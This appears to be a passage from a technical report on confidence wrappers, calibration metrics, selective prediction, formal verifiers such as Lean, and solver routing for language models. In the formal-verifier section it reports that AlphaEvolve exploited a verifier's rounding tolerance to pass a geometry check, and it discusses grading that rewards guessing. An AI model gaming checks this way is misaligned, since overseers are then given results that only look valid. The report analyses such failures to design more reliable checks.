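*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out how a classifier should balance errors against refusals. The table shows such a rule applied to the thousand problems at 1,000 tokens each, where the solver solves 540 of the 600 easy problems and 80 of the 400 hard ones.

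| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Threshold | Score if the gate releases everything | Score if it releases only the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 582 | 534 |
| 1 | 50% | 240 | 480 |
| 3 | 75% | −520 | 360 |
| 9 | 90% | −2,800 | 0 |

At c = 1, withholding the hard problems doubles the score. The gate gives up 80 right answers and avoids 320 wrong ones.

The wrapper has to score easy and hard problems differently to make this gain. A wrapper corrected only on average would give every answer 62%, the solver's overall accuracy. Its ECE would be zero, since 62% of the answers are right, but its scores wouldn't help the gate choose which answers to release. At c = 1, 62% is above the threshold, so the gate releases everything and scores 240. At c = 3, 62% is below the threshold, so the gate withholds everything and scores 0, where 360 was possible. Temperature scaling can't fix this,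 because any correction that depends only on the score keeps equal scores equal.

The AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which the ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The constant wrapper has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. A wrapper that assigns 90% confidence to easy problems and 20% to hard ones also has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.86.

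The same thing happens with real models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) fitted four standard corrections to the confidence scores of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the calibration and test samples came from the same random split, all four corrections brought the ECE of almost every score close to zero, even for the least informative scores. AUROC still separated good scores from bad ones, because applying an increasing function to a score doesn't change its AUROC. A low ECE after post-hoc calibration is therefore weak evidence that a gate will work.

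### Risk and coverage

Engineers often can't assign a value to c, so they evaluate the gate at every threshold. Coverage is the share of problems that the gate lets through, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Releasing only the easy problems gives 60% coverage and 10% risk, while releasing everything gives 100% coverage and 38% risk. Releasing the easy problems and a random half of the hard ones gives 80% coverage and 27.5% risk. The constant wrapper can only withhold at random, so its risk is 38% at any coverage.

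Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The area is about 0.17 for the wrapper that separates easy from hard and 0.38 for the constant one. The average score under the threshold rule can also be computed from a point on the curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, where τ is the threshold, and shows that the average score equals coverage × (1 − risk − τ). With τ = 0.5, releasing only the easy problems earns 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.24 per problem, against 0.12 for releasing all of them. These correspond to the 480 and 240 points in the table, on a scale half as large.

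On real models, the gains vary a lot. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asked small models to judge their own answers and used the judgement as the score. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, compared with using the answer's average log-likelihood. When the gate had to keep errors at 10%, coverage rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summing the log-likelihood instead of averaging it did better, at 37.5%.

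*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a gate with a model trained to abstain. Plain accuracy counts a withheld answer as wrong, while the hallucination rate counts it as right, so the paper adjusts the gate's threshold until both systems answer equally often and then compares their error rates.

### Reading the text or reading the activations

A wrapper may use only the question and the answer, or it may also use numbers from inside the solver, such as its activations. A text-only wrapper can be used even when the solver belongs to another company and returns only its answers, but reading activations requires access to the running network.

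Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B into a text-only estimator that reads a question, a response and the name of the model that wrote the response, and returns the chance that the response is right. They trained it on graded answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with roughly 10,000 answers from each of eight models. These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and included Qwen3-8B itself. They tested the estimator on new questions.

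| Estimator | Llama3.1-8B: ECE | Llama3.1-8B: AUROC | Gemma3-27B: ECE | Gemma3-27B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgement, no training on past results | 21.9% | 0.81 | 19.7% | 0.71 |
| Trained on this solver's results only | 1.7% | 0.86 | 3.7% | 0.81 |
| Trained on the results of eight solvers | 2.3% | 0.89 | 2.9% | 0.87 |

A simple correction would give much of the improvement in ECE, but the higher AUROC means that past results also helped the estimator separate right answers from wrong ones. When a gate had to keep errors at 5%, this estimator gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own token-based confidence.

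Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own success. They trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to do the same, reached 78.2%. When the response was visible too, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the answers. So a text-only wrapper can use a separate, stronger model to predict whether the solver is correct, without the solver assessing itself.

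The solver's activations may contain information that its text doesn't. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or those of other models reading the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe trained on one model's activations could often predict whether another would be right just by predicting whether its own model would be. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. The probes used activations from before the model had done any work, so the result doesn't cover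 activations during a long calculation.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations from the answer itself raised the AUROC of error prediction over a baseline. The baseline combined everything they could get without activations, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. The tasks came from cybersecurity, and the solvers had 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the solver had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or a software weakness, the gain was at most 0.0043. The identifier alone already predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the solvers, so there was little left to gain. On multiple-choice questions, where the output can be as short as one letter, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama. The baseline for Llama's figure also included its full response.

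*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) provides the most striking case for reading activations. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and half did. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of that information had reached the output, where the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. But the difference was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Temperature scaling couldn't have changed those answers, because dividing a positive number by a temperature leaves it positive. Subtracting one fitted constant did change them, and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

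When Villuri and colleagues had the models write conclusions instead, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, and a stronger solver would presumably make mistakes that are harder to see.

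Some other comparisons favour activations, though not always for the stated reason. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model wrote down. The probe had an ECE of 4.4%, against 9.3% for the written probabilities, which were badly overconfident at the high end, where forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. But the probe and the written probabilities had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, so the probe's lower ECE may come mostly from training on outcomes. A correction fitted to the written probabilities might have closed the gap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), scores based on outputs generally had a lower ECE than probes once both had such a correction.

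*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives stronger support for using activations, since its probe was more accurate and better calibrated than existing post-hoc methods, although with one model and one benchmark. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests that activations might matter most for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. They helped with this even early in the reasoning, when they added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty. In the thousand-problem example, a gate would need this information to release some of the 80 right answers among the hard problems while holding back the 320 wrong ones.

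### A guarantee that holds on average

Split conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a probability the user chooses, say 90%. The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor. The method is simplest to apply to multiple-choice questions, where all the options are available in advance.

Engineers first collect n calibration questions with known answers. For each, they compute 1 minus the solver's confidence in the right option, so a higher number means a larger error. They then sort these numbers. The quantile is the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest number. If the quantile is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option whose confidence is at least 0.15.

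The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the 99 others. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right option. The guarantee holds even if the solver's confidence is inaccurate, though poor confidence makes the sets larger.

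The 90% is an average over questions. The sets might contain the right option for 98% of easy questions and 78% of hard ones, which averages 90% when 60% of the questions are easy. A user who asks only hard questions gets 78%. If only 40% of new questions are easy, the average falls to 86%, because the mix no longer matches that of the calibration questions. Computing a separate quantile for each type of question helps if the wrapper can tell the types apart.

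The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the answers a gate releases. Suppose the gate answers only when the set has a single option, which happens for 500 of 1,000 questions. All 100 failures could be among those 500, and then only 80% of the released answers would be right. A gate therefore needs a limit on the selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the task as choosing a threshold that keeps this risk within a limit while letting the gate answer as many questions as possible.

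Shifts in the data are a problem for every method in this section. When the activation oracle tests used different secret words for calibration and testing, the corrections worked less well than on a random split. In the yes-or-no experiment, a constant fitted on some logical structures worked on new ones, but accuracy fell to between 63% and 75% when Villuri and colleagues applied it to a differently worded prompt that had shifted the logits a lot. If engineers notice the shift, recalibration can require little new data. On a new dataset, the text-only estimator of Xiao and colleagues matched the ECE of an estimator trained on that dataset after recalibration with only 5% of the new data.

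### Does a gate answer the problem of guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making things up partly because of how people grade them. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones examined in the paper, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. A model optimised for these benchmarks learns to guess, like a student in an exam without penalties for wrong answers.

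Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading so that each question comes with an instruction to answer only if confidence is above t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold rule from above with c = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A model that does well at every value of t must have good information about its own reliability and use it to decide whether to answer. In this report's terms, the proposal trains a self-model into the solver.

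An outside gate can decide whether to abstain, so the solver doesn't have to. Under right-or-wrong grading, the solver's best response is the answer most likely to be right, however unlikely that is, so it gains nothing by making that decision itself. The gate can then withhold poor guesses. In this respect, the usual grading suits a design that keeps the solver ignorant of itself.

But the gate doesn't remove the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, because benchmarks grade the whole system. In the thousand-problem example, the gate cuts wrong answers from 380 to 60 but also lowers the score from 620 to 540, so a company competing on that benchmark would switch it off.

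Training can also damage the signals a gate uses. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. Temperature scaling can undo the damage if training has only inflated all the scores, but if right and wrong answers now look equally confident, no correction of those scores will separate them.

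A gate is also cruder than a model that can express doubt. When asked for a date, a model with information about its own uncertainty might answer "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September", whereas a gate can only release or withhold the exact date.

### What the wrapper holds

A fitted wrapper is in effect a record of the solver's past reliability. For the thousand problems, the simplest useful wrapper is a table with two rows, 90% for easy problems and 20% for hard ones. Temperature scaling reduces the record to one number, and the estimator of Xiao and colleagues stores it in the weights of an 8-billion-parameter network. The solver has no access to the record in any of these cases.

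A wrapper can derive some confidence scores from token probabilities, activations or the text of several attempts without adding anything to the solver's input. But the self-judgement scores on ARC-Challenge and the probabilities that forecasting models write require the solver to assess itself, as Dahal and colleagues' workers do.

The table is valid only for the conditions in which engineers filled it in. With 8,000 tokens, the solver gets half of the hard problems right, but a wrapper fitted at 1,000 tokens would still assign them 20% confidence. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the threshold is 33%, and the gate would withhold 400 answers worth 100 points in total. The wrapper therefore needs the token budget, which the controller can send it directly, without going through the solver.

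## Generators whose output is checked by a formal verifier

Unlike a confidence wrapper, a formal verifier doesn't need a record of the solver's past reliability. It applies fixed rules to check whether a proposed proof establishes a statement, or whether a program meets its specification.

The solver works in a loop with a formal verifier. It proposes a candidate, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. A small program then releases an accepted candidate or calls the solver again after a rejection, until the allowed number of attempts runs out. Engineers often call the solver in such a loop a generator because it supplies candidates, most of which can be bad.

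### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first has to define "even", for example as "twice some whole number". The proof then uses a law already in Lean's library to rewrite the sum 2k + 2m as 2(k + m), which is twice the whole number k + m. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or axioms. If the author writes k × m instead of k + m, the kernel rejects the proof, because 2k + 2m does not generally equal 2(k × m).

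An author can leave a gap in a proof by typing the keyword "sorry", and Lean will accept it with a warning. A finished proof is usually expected to compile without "sorry" or extra axioms, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) spells out.

Lean's kernel takes no information about who wrote a proof, so it gives the same verdict whether the author was a professor, a language model or a program that types at random. The text-only estimator of Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, takes the name of the model that wrote the answer as an input, because the same answer may deserve more trust from one solver than from another. Lean's check also doesn't require the solver to have a model of itself, since an overconfident solver gets no more wrong proofs past the kernel than a less confident one.

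A rejection is less informative than an acceptance because it shows only that this proof fails. The statement may still be true, and the next attempt may succeed. The verifier's output therefore isn't enough to decide when to stop trying, and choosing that point well takes some estimate of what the solver can do.

### Eight short attempts or one long one

In the thousand-problem example, the solver gets 20% of the hard problems right with 1,000 tokens and 50% with 8,000. Suppose it instead makes up to eight independent attempts of 1,000 tokens, each with a 20% chance of success. All eight fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With a perfect verifier, a loop that stops at the first success therefore finds a right answer 83% of the time, and on average it uses about half as many tokens as the single 8,000-token attempt.

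Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts are right, all 20 pass, along with 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 28 accepted answers, or 71%, are right.

| Method on the 400 hard problems | Right | Wrong but released | No answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8,000-token attempt, no verifier | 200 | 200 | 0 | 3.2 million |
| Up to eight 1,000-token attempts, perfect verifier | 333 | 0 | 67 | 1.7 million |
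| Up to eight 1,000-token attempts, verifier passes 10% of wrong answers | 265 | 106 | 29 | 1.3 million |

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

With the same imperfect verifier, accepted answers are much less likely to be right on harder problems. At p = 1%, only 9% of them are right. Raising that to 95% would require a verifier that passes no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. A loop that is likely to fail hundreds of times before it succeeds therefore needs a verifier that almost never errs, which is why formal rules suit very hard problems.

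The 83% depends on the attempts being independent, with the same chance of success on every problem. But the 20% is an average over 400 problems. If the solver always solves 80 of them and never solves the rest, seven extra attempts per problem solve no more. If it instead has a 40% chance on each of 200 problems and no chance on the other 200, the average is still 20%, but eight attempts per problem solve about 197 problems, slightly fewer than the one long attempt.

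### GPT-4 as its own verifier

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured how much a sound verifier helps and what happens when the checker is not independent of the solver. It tested GPT-4 on 100 instances of each of four tasks. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

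In one arrangement, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, its criticism and the whole history went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the other arrangements, an ordinary program checked the answer, such as a mathematics library that evaluated the expression or a short routine that compared the colours at the two ends of every link. The last column, calculated from the first, shows what 15 independent attempts would achieve if every instance were equally hard.

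| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, solver told only "wrong" | Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 54% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | over 99% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 46% |

Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier on the Game of 24, it passed 10.4% of wrong answers, almost the same rate as the invented verifier above, and rejected 20.7% of right ones. With a solver that succeeds 5% of the time, those rates would make only about 29% of accepted answers right. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and ended on worse ones. GPT-4 also sometimes contradicted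 its own arithmetic. Given expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct.

For an algorithm, checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Checking a graph colouring takes one pass over the links, for example, while finding one can take a long search. Stechly and colleagues argue that we can infer little from this about a language model, which may be retrieving familiar patterns both when it solves and when it checks.

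Repeated attempts helped much less than they would have if the attempts were independent. With 25 attempts at the Game of 24, GPT-4 reached 42%, compared with the 72% expected from independent attempts. That estimate is rough because it is based on only five successes in 100, but the gap was large on all four tasks. GPT-4 probably had a fair chance on some instances and almost none on others.

The comparison also bears on whether a solver can stay ignorant of its own failures. Restarting GPT-4 from the same prompt, without mentioning earlier attempts, did about as well as telling it that its last answer was wrong. Restarts also use fewer tokens because the prompt doesn't grow, and 25 of them beat 15 rounds of "wrong" on every task. Blocksworld is the exception to the general pattern, since naming the first faulty move raised accuracy to 87%, against 72% for 25 restarts. But a system could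 tell the solver about a faulty move without telling it that the plan was its own.

The results support LLM-Modulo, a proposal by the same group in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). A language model suggests plans, and outside critics test them. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model as an approximate source of knowledge. Where no single sound verifier exists, Stechly and colleagues would use many partial critics, each testing one criterion, and treat their agreement as verification. For a travel plan, one critic might add up the prices and another compare the train times, but a plan that passes both could still fail on criteria that neither tests.

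GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models seem to check much better. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Scientific American presented as progress against models making things up.

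Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof mistakenly used −1 as the double root instead of 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors.

GPT-4's performance collapsed when it checked its own answers, but current models probably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 88% when it ranked proofs for Dahal and colleagues. That still leaves many errors that a self-checking loop could amplify, while a sound verifier by definition passes no wrong answers.

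### AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built all three systems around an automatic check, but they differ in what happens to the verdict.

AlphaProof generates proofs in Lean, one step at a time, and Lean checks them. It combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that DeepMind developed for chess and Go. AlphaProof trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, so Lean's verdicts change the generator's weights. To provide enough practice material, another model translated about a million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million Lean statements, according to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025). Many translations were surely imperfect, but a mistranslated problem can still serve as practice because Lean can check proofs of it.

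At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a joint score of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

FunSearch, from 2023, uses a language model to write short programs. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. The model wrote a rule for choosing points, and an ordinary program ran the rule, checked that no three points were on a line and counted them. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The system put its better programs back into the prompt and requested an improved version, without changing the model's weights.

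AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends this method to longer programs, which Gemini models edit. The models are given earlier programs with their scores, and here too the scores guide the search without being used to train the generator. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve come closer to a self-ignorant solver than AlphaProof does, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Their evaluators share no weights with the generator, the generator stays frozen, and the feedback describes programs, which the prompt need not identify as the model's own. AlphaProof shares a training signal with its verifier, which violates one of the conditions for separation. That may matter less with Lean than with a learned judge, because Lean accepts only valid proofs.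 But AlphaZero-style training also teaches the network to estimate how close a partial proof is to completion, which is already a judgement about its own progress.

### Checked and unchecked mathematics in 2026

Formally verified generators have since moved from contest problems to open ones. According to Engineer News (2026), AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. With a 9% success rate on the conjectures, it would be burdensome for people to referee every attempt, but Lean checks the proofs automatically, so failed attempts use only computation.

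OpenAI's results this year show the difference between checked and unchecked work. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs for all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

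| Announced in 2026 | Result | What Lean has checked | What it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | Ten long-open problems | All ten results | – |
| September 8 | A fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations | The theorem | The written proof, which differs from the Lean proof |
| October 6 | 372 families of results in 722 manuscripts | About 42% of the main results | The other 58% |
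| October 26 | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The formal version of the result | Whether its formal statement says what people take it to say |
| October 26 | Existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics | Nothing made public | A 1,147-page proof that OpenAI is withholding |

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. Checking therefore added only about a fifth to the time, at least for this result.

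The October collection is much less uniform. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered worthwhile. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relayed that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 of these have been formalised and about 216 have not.

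OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the number remaining as 719. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, although a search might have found a different proof of the same claim.

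Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London examined 30 of the collection's manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the majority without a Lean proof, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. This matters because, by the formula above, a reader needs the solver's success rate to work out how much to trust an unformalised proof that has passed an imperfect review.

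The October 26 claims are harder to classify. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reported that OpenAI published a Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Two of the people who proposed the conjecture in 1999 joined the group reviewing the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the Yang–Mills proof went to a committee of physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced of it before releasing it.

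### What a passed check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. If someone asks a generator for a counterexample and forgets the word "positive", the generator can return 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will accept it. A stronger search makes this mistake more dangerous because it will find loopholes that a weaker one might miss. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, where people still had to read what the formal statement covered.

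The written explanation can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues describe a common procedure in which an AI system receives a faithful formal statement and an ordinary-language proof, then revises a Lean version until Lean accepts it. The procedure does not test whether the Lean proof follows the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the Lean proof is more likely to use a different argument.

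They found this kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper needs control of four more derivatives of its input than of its output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another bound differs in both its form and its derivation. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied, according to the Hindustan Times, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem would still be verified, but the written proof that readers are trying to learn from would have no formal guarantee.

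Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. The result rules out a program that always translates such text into Lean correctly. But it concerns the worst case, and doesn't show that mathematicians usually fail when they translate ordinary statements into Lean, which they do all the time.

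Programs are more likely than proofs to be checked badly, because engineers usually test programs on examples. If a verifier runs a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three correct outputs will pass, even though it fails on every other list. AlphaEvolve has produced subtler cases. Terence Tao, a mathematician who worked with the system, described a task that required placing points so that each had several others at exactly the same distance. The verifier allowed a tiny rounding error, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another, so that the distances looked equal. Selecting outputs by score can produce such an exploit even if the generator has no model of the verifier or of itself.

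A formal verifier protects against one kind of failure, a candidate that doesn't meet its specification. Like the cancer cure from Byrnes's oracle, a program can meet its specification and still cause harm that the specification doesn't cover.

Most questions have no formal verifier. Nobody has written rules that decide whether a diagnosis is right, a historical account is fair, or a policy will work, and the outcome of a forecast is known too late to help choose the forecast. A program can check parts of some of this work, such as whether a legal brief cites real cases or a treatment plan avoids known drug interactions, but not the main judgement. For that, a self-ignorant solver has to rely on a learned verifier or a confidence wrapper, and both can pass wrong answers.

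## Predicting which solver will succeed: algorithm selection and model routers

A verifier can judge an answer only after a solver has produced one. When several solvers are available, a system can also try to predict from the problem alone which will succeed. For language models, engineers call the part that makes this prediction a router. Computer scientists had already studied the general problem for decades as algorithm selection.

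John Rice formulated the algorithm selection problem in 1976. As *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012) presents it, his formulation has a set of problems, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance such as running time. For each problem x, a program computes features f(x), a list of numbers that describe the problem, such as its size. A selection mapping S then chooses the algorithm S(f(x)) to run on x. The task is to find a good S. COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* defines the task as finding the mapping with the best average performance over problems drawn from some distribution, so a mapping that suits one mix of problems may do badly on another.

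The 2012 survey also cites a 2003 proof that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, which means no program can always make the right choice. Practical selectors therefore learn from past results.

A selector has to beat the single best solver, the one with the best average when it handles every problem. The ceiling is the per-problem best, often called the oracle, which takes whichever solver turns out to do best on each problem. No real selector can match it reliably because it uses results that exist only after the solvers have run. At the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic problems, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the 300 problems in one track, and the oracle would have solved 92%. Researchers often report how much of this gap a selector closes:

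share of the gap closed = (selector − single best) / (oracle − single best)

### Two solvers, one router

Suppose solver A is the solver from the thousand-problem example, with its 1,000-token budget. It solves 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones. Solver B costs the same to run and solves 60% of the easy problems and 45% of the hard ones.

| How the system chooses | Easy problems right (of 600) | Hard problems right (of 400) | Total right |
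|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| At random | 450 | 130 | 580 |
| Always A | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Router that misjudges 20% of each class | 504 | 160 | 664 |
| Router that always recognises the class | 540 | 180 | 720 |

The perfect router gets 720 problems right, 100 more than A alone, with no more tokens. The imperfect one sends 120 easy problems to B and 80 hard problems to A, so it achieves only 44% of that gain. If it misjudged 36% of the easy problems and 36% of the hard ones, it would do no better than A alone.

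Its mistakes also differ in severity. Sending an easy problem to B loses 0.3 right answers on average, and sending a hard one to A loses 0.25. If B got 89% of the easy problems right, sending one there would hardly matter. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, criticised selectors trained as ordinary classifiers because such training penalises every wrong choice equally, even when the chosen solver is nearly as good as the best.

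A router that uses only difficulty can score at most 720. A higher score is possible because some of the 80 hard problems that A solves will be ones that B fails. If the two solvers succeed independently within each class, at least one of them solves 576 easy problems and 224 hard ones, so the oracle scores 800. Relative to that score, the perfect router closes 56% of the gap and the imperfect one 24%. If the solvers' successes overlap completely, the oracle scores 720. Routing therefore gains little when the solvers in a pool fail on the same problems.

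### SATzilla

SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT solvers differ enormously in speed from one formula to the next. People usually picked the solver with the best average performance, and Xu and colleagues argued that this led them to neglect solvers that were poor on average but excellent on particular formulas.

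SATzilla picks a solver for each formula. Its developers first gather a representative set of formulas and a group of solvers whose running times are relatively uncorrelated. They then choose features that are quick to compute and related to a formula's difficulty, and run every solver on every training formula.

From these runs they fit a separate model for each solver, which predicts the logarithm of its running time:

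predicted log running time = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature or the product of two features, and each w is a fitted weight. Ridge regression fits the weights, with a small penalty on large ones to keep the result numerically stable. The model uses the logarithm of running time because running times vary so widely. On a log scale, a prediction that is off by a factor of two counts the same for a one-second run as for a one-hour run. If the model were fitted to times in seconds, the longest runs would dominate the fit.

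When a new formula arrives, SATzilla first runs two pre-solvers, one after the other, for a short, fixed time. These solve the very easy formulas, so the models that predict running time are only used on harder ones. If neither pre-solver succeeds, SATzilla computes the formula's features and uses them to predict each solver's running time. If the predictions are 40 seconds, 5 minutes and 2 hours, it runs the 40-second solver and, if that crashes, the 5-minute one. If the features take too long to compute, it runs a backup solver chosen in advance.

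Adding a solver to SATzilla's pool can make its results worse, because SATzilla will keep choosing that solver if a model badly underestimates its running time. The developers therefore search for the subset of solvers that performs best on separate validation formulas.

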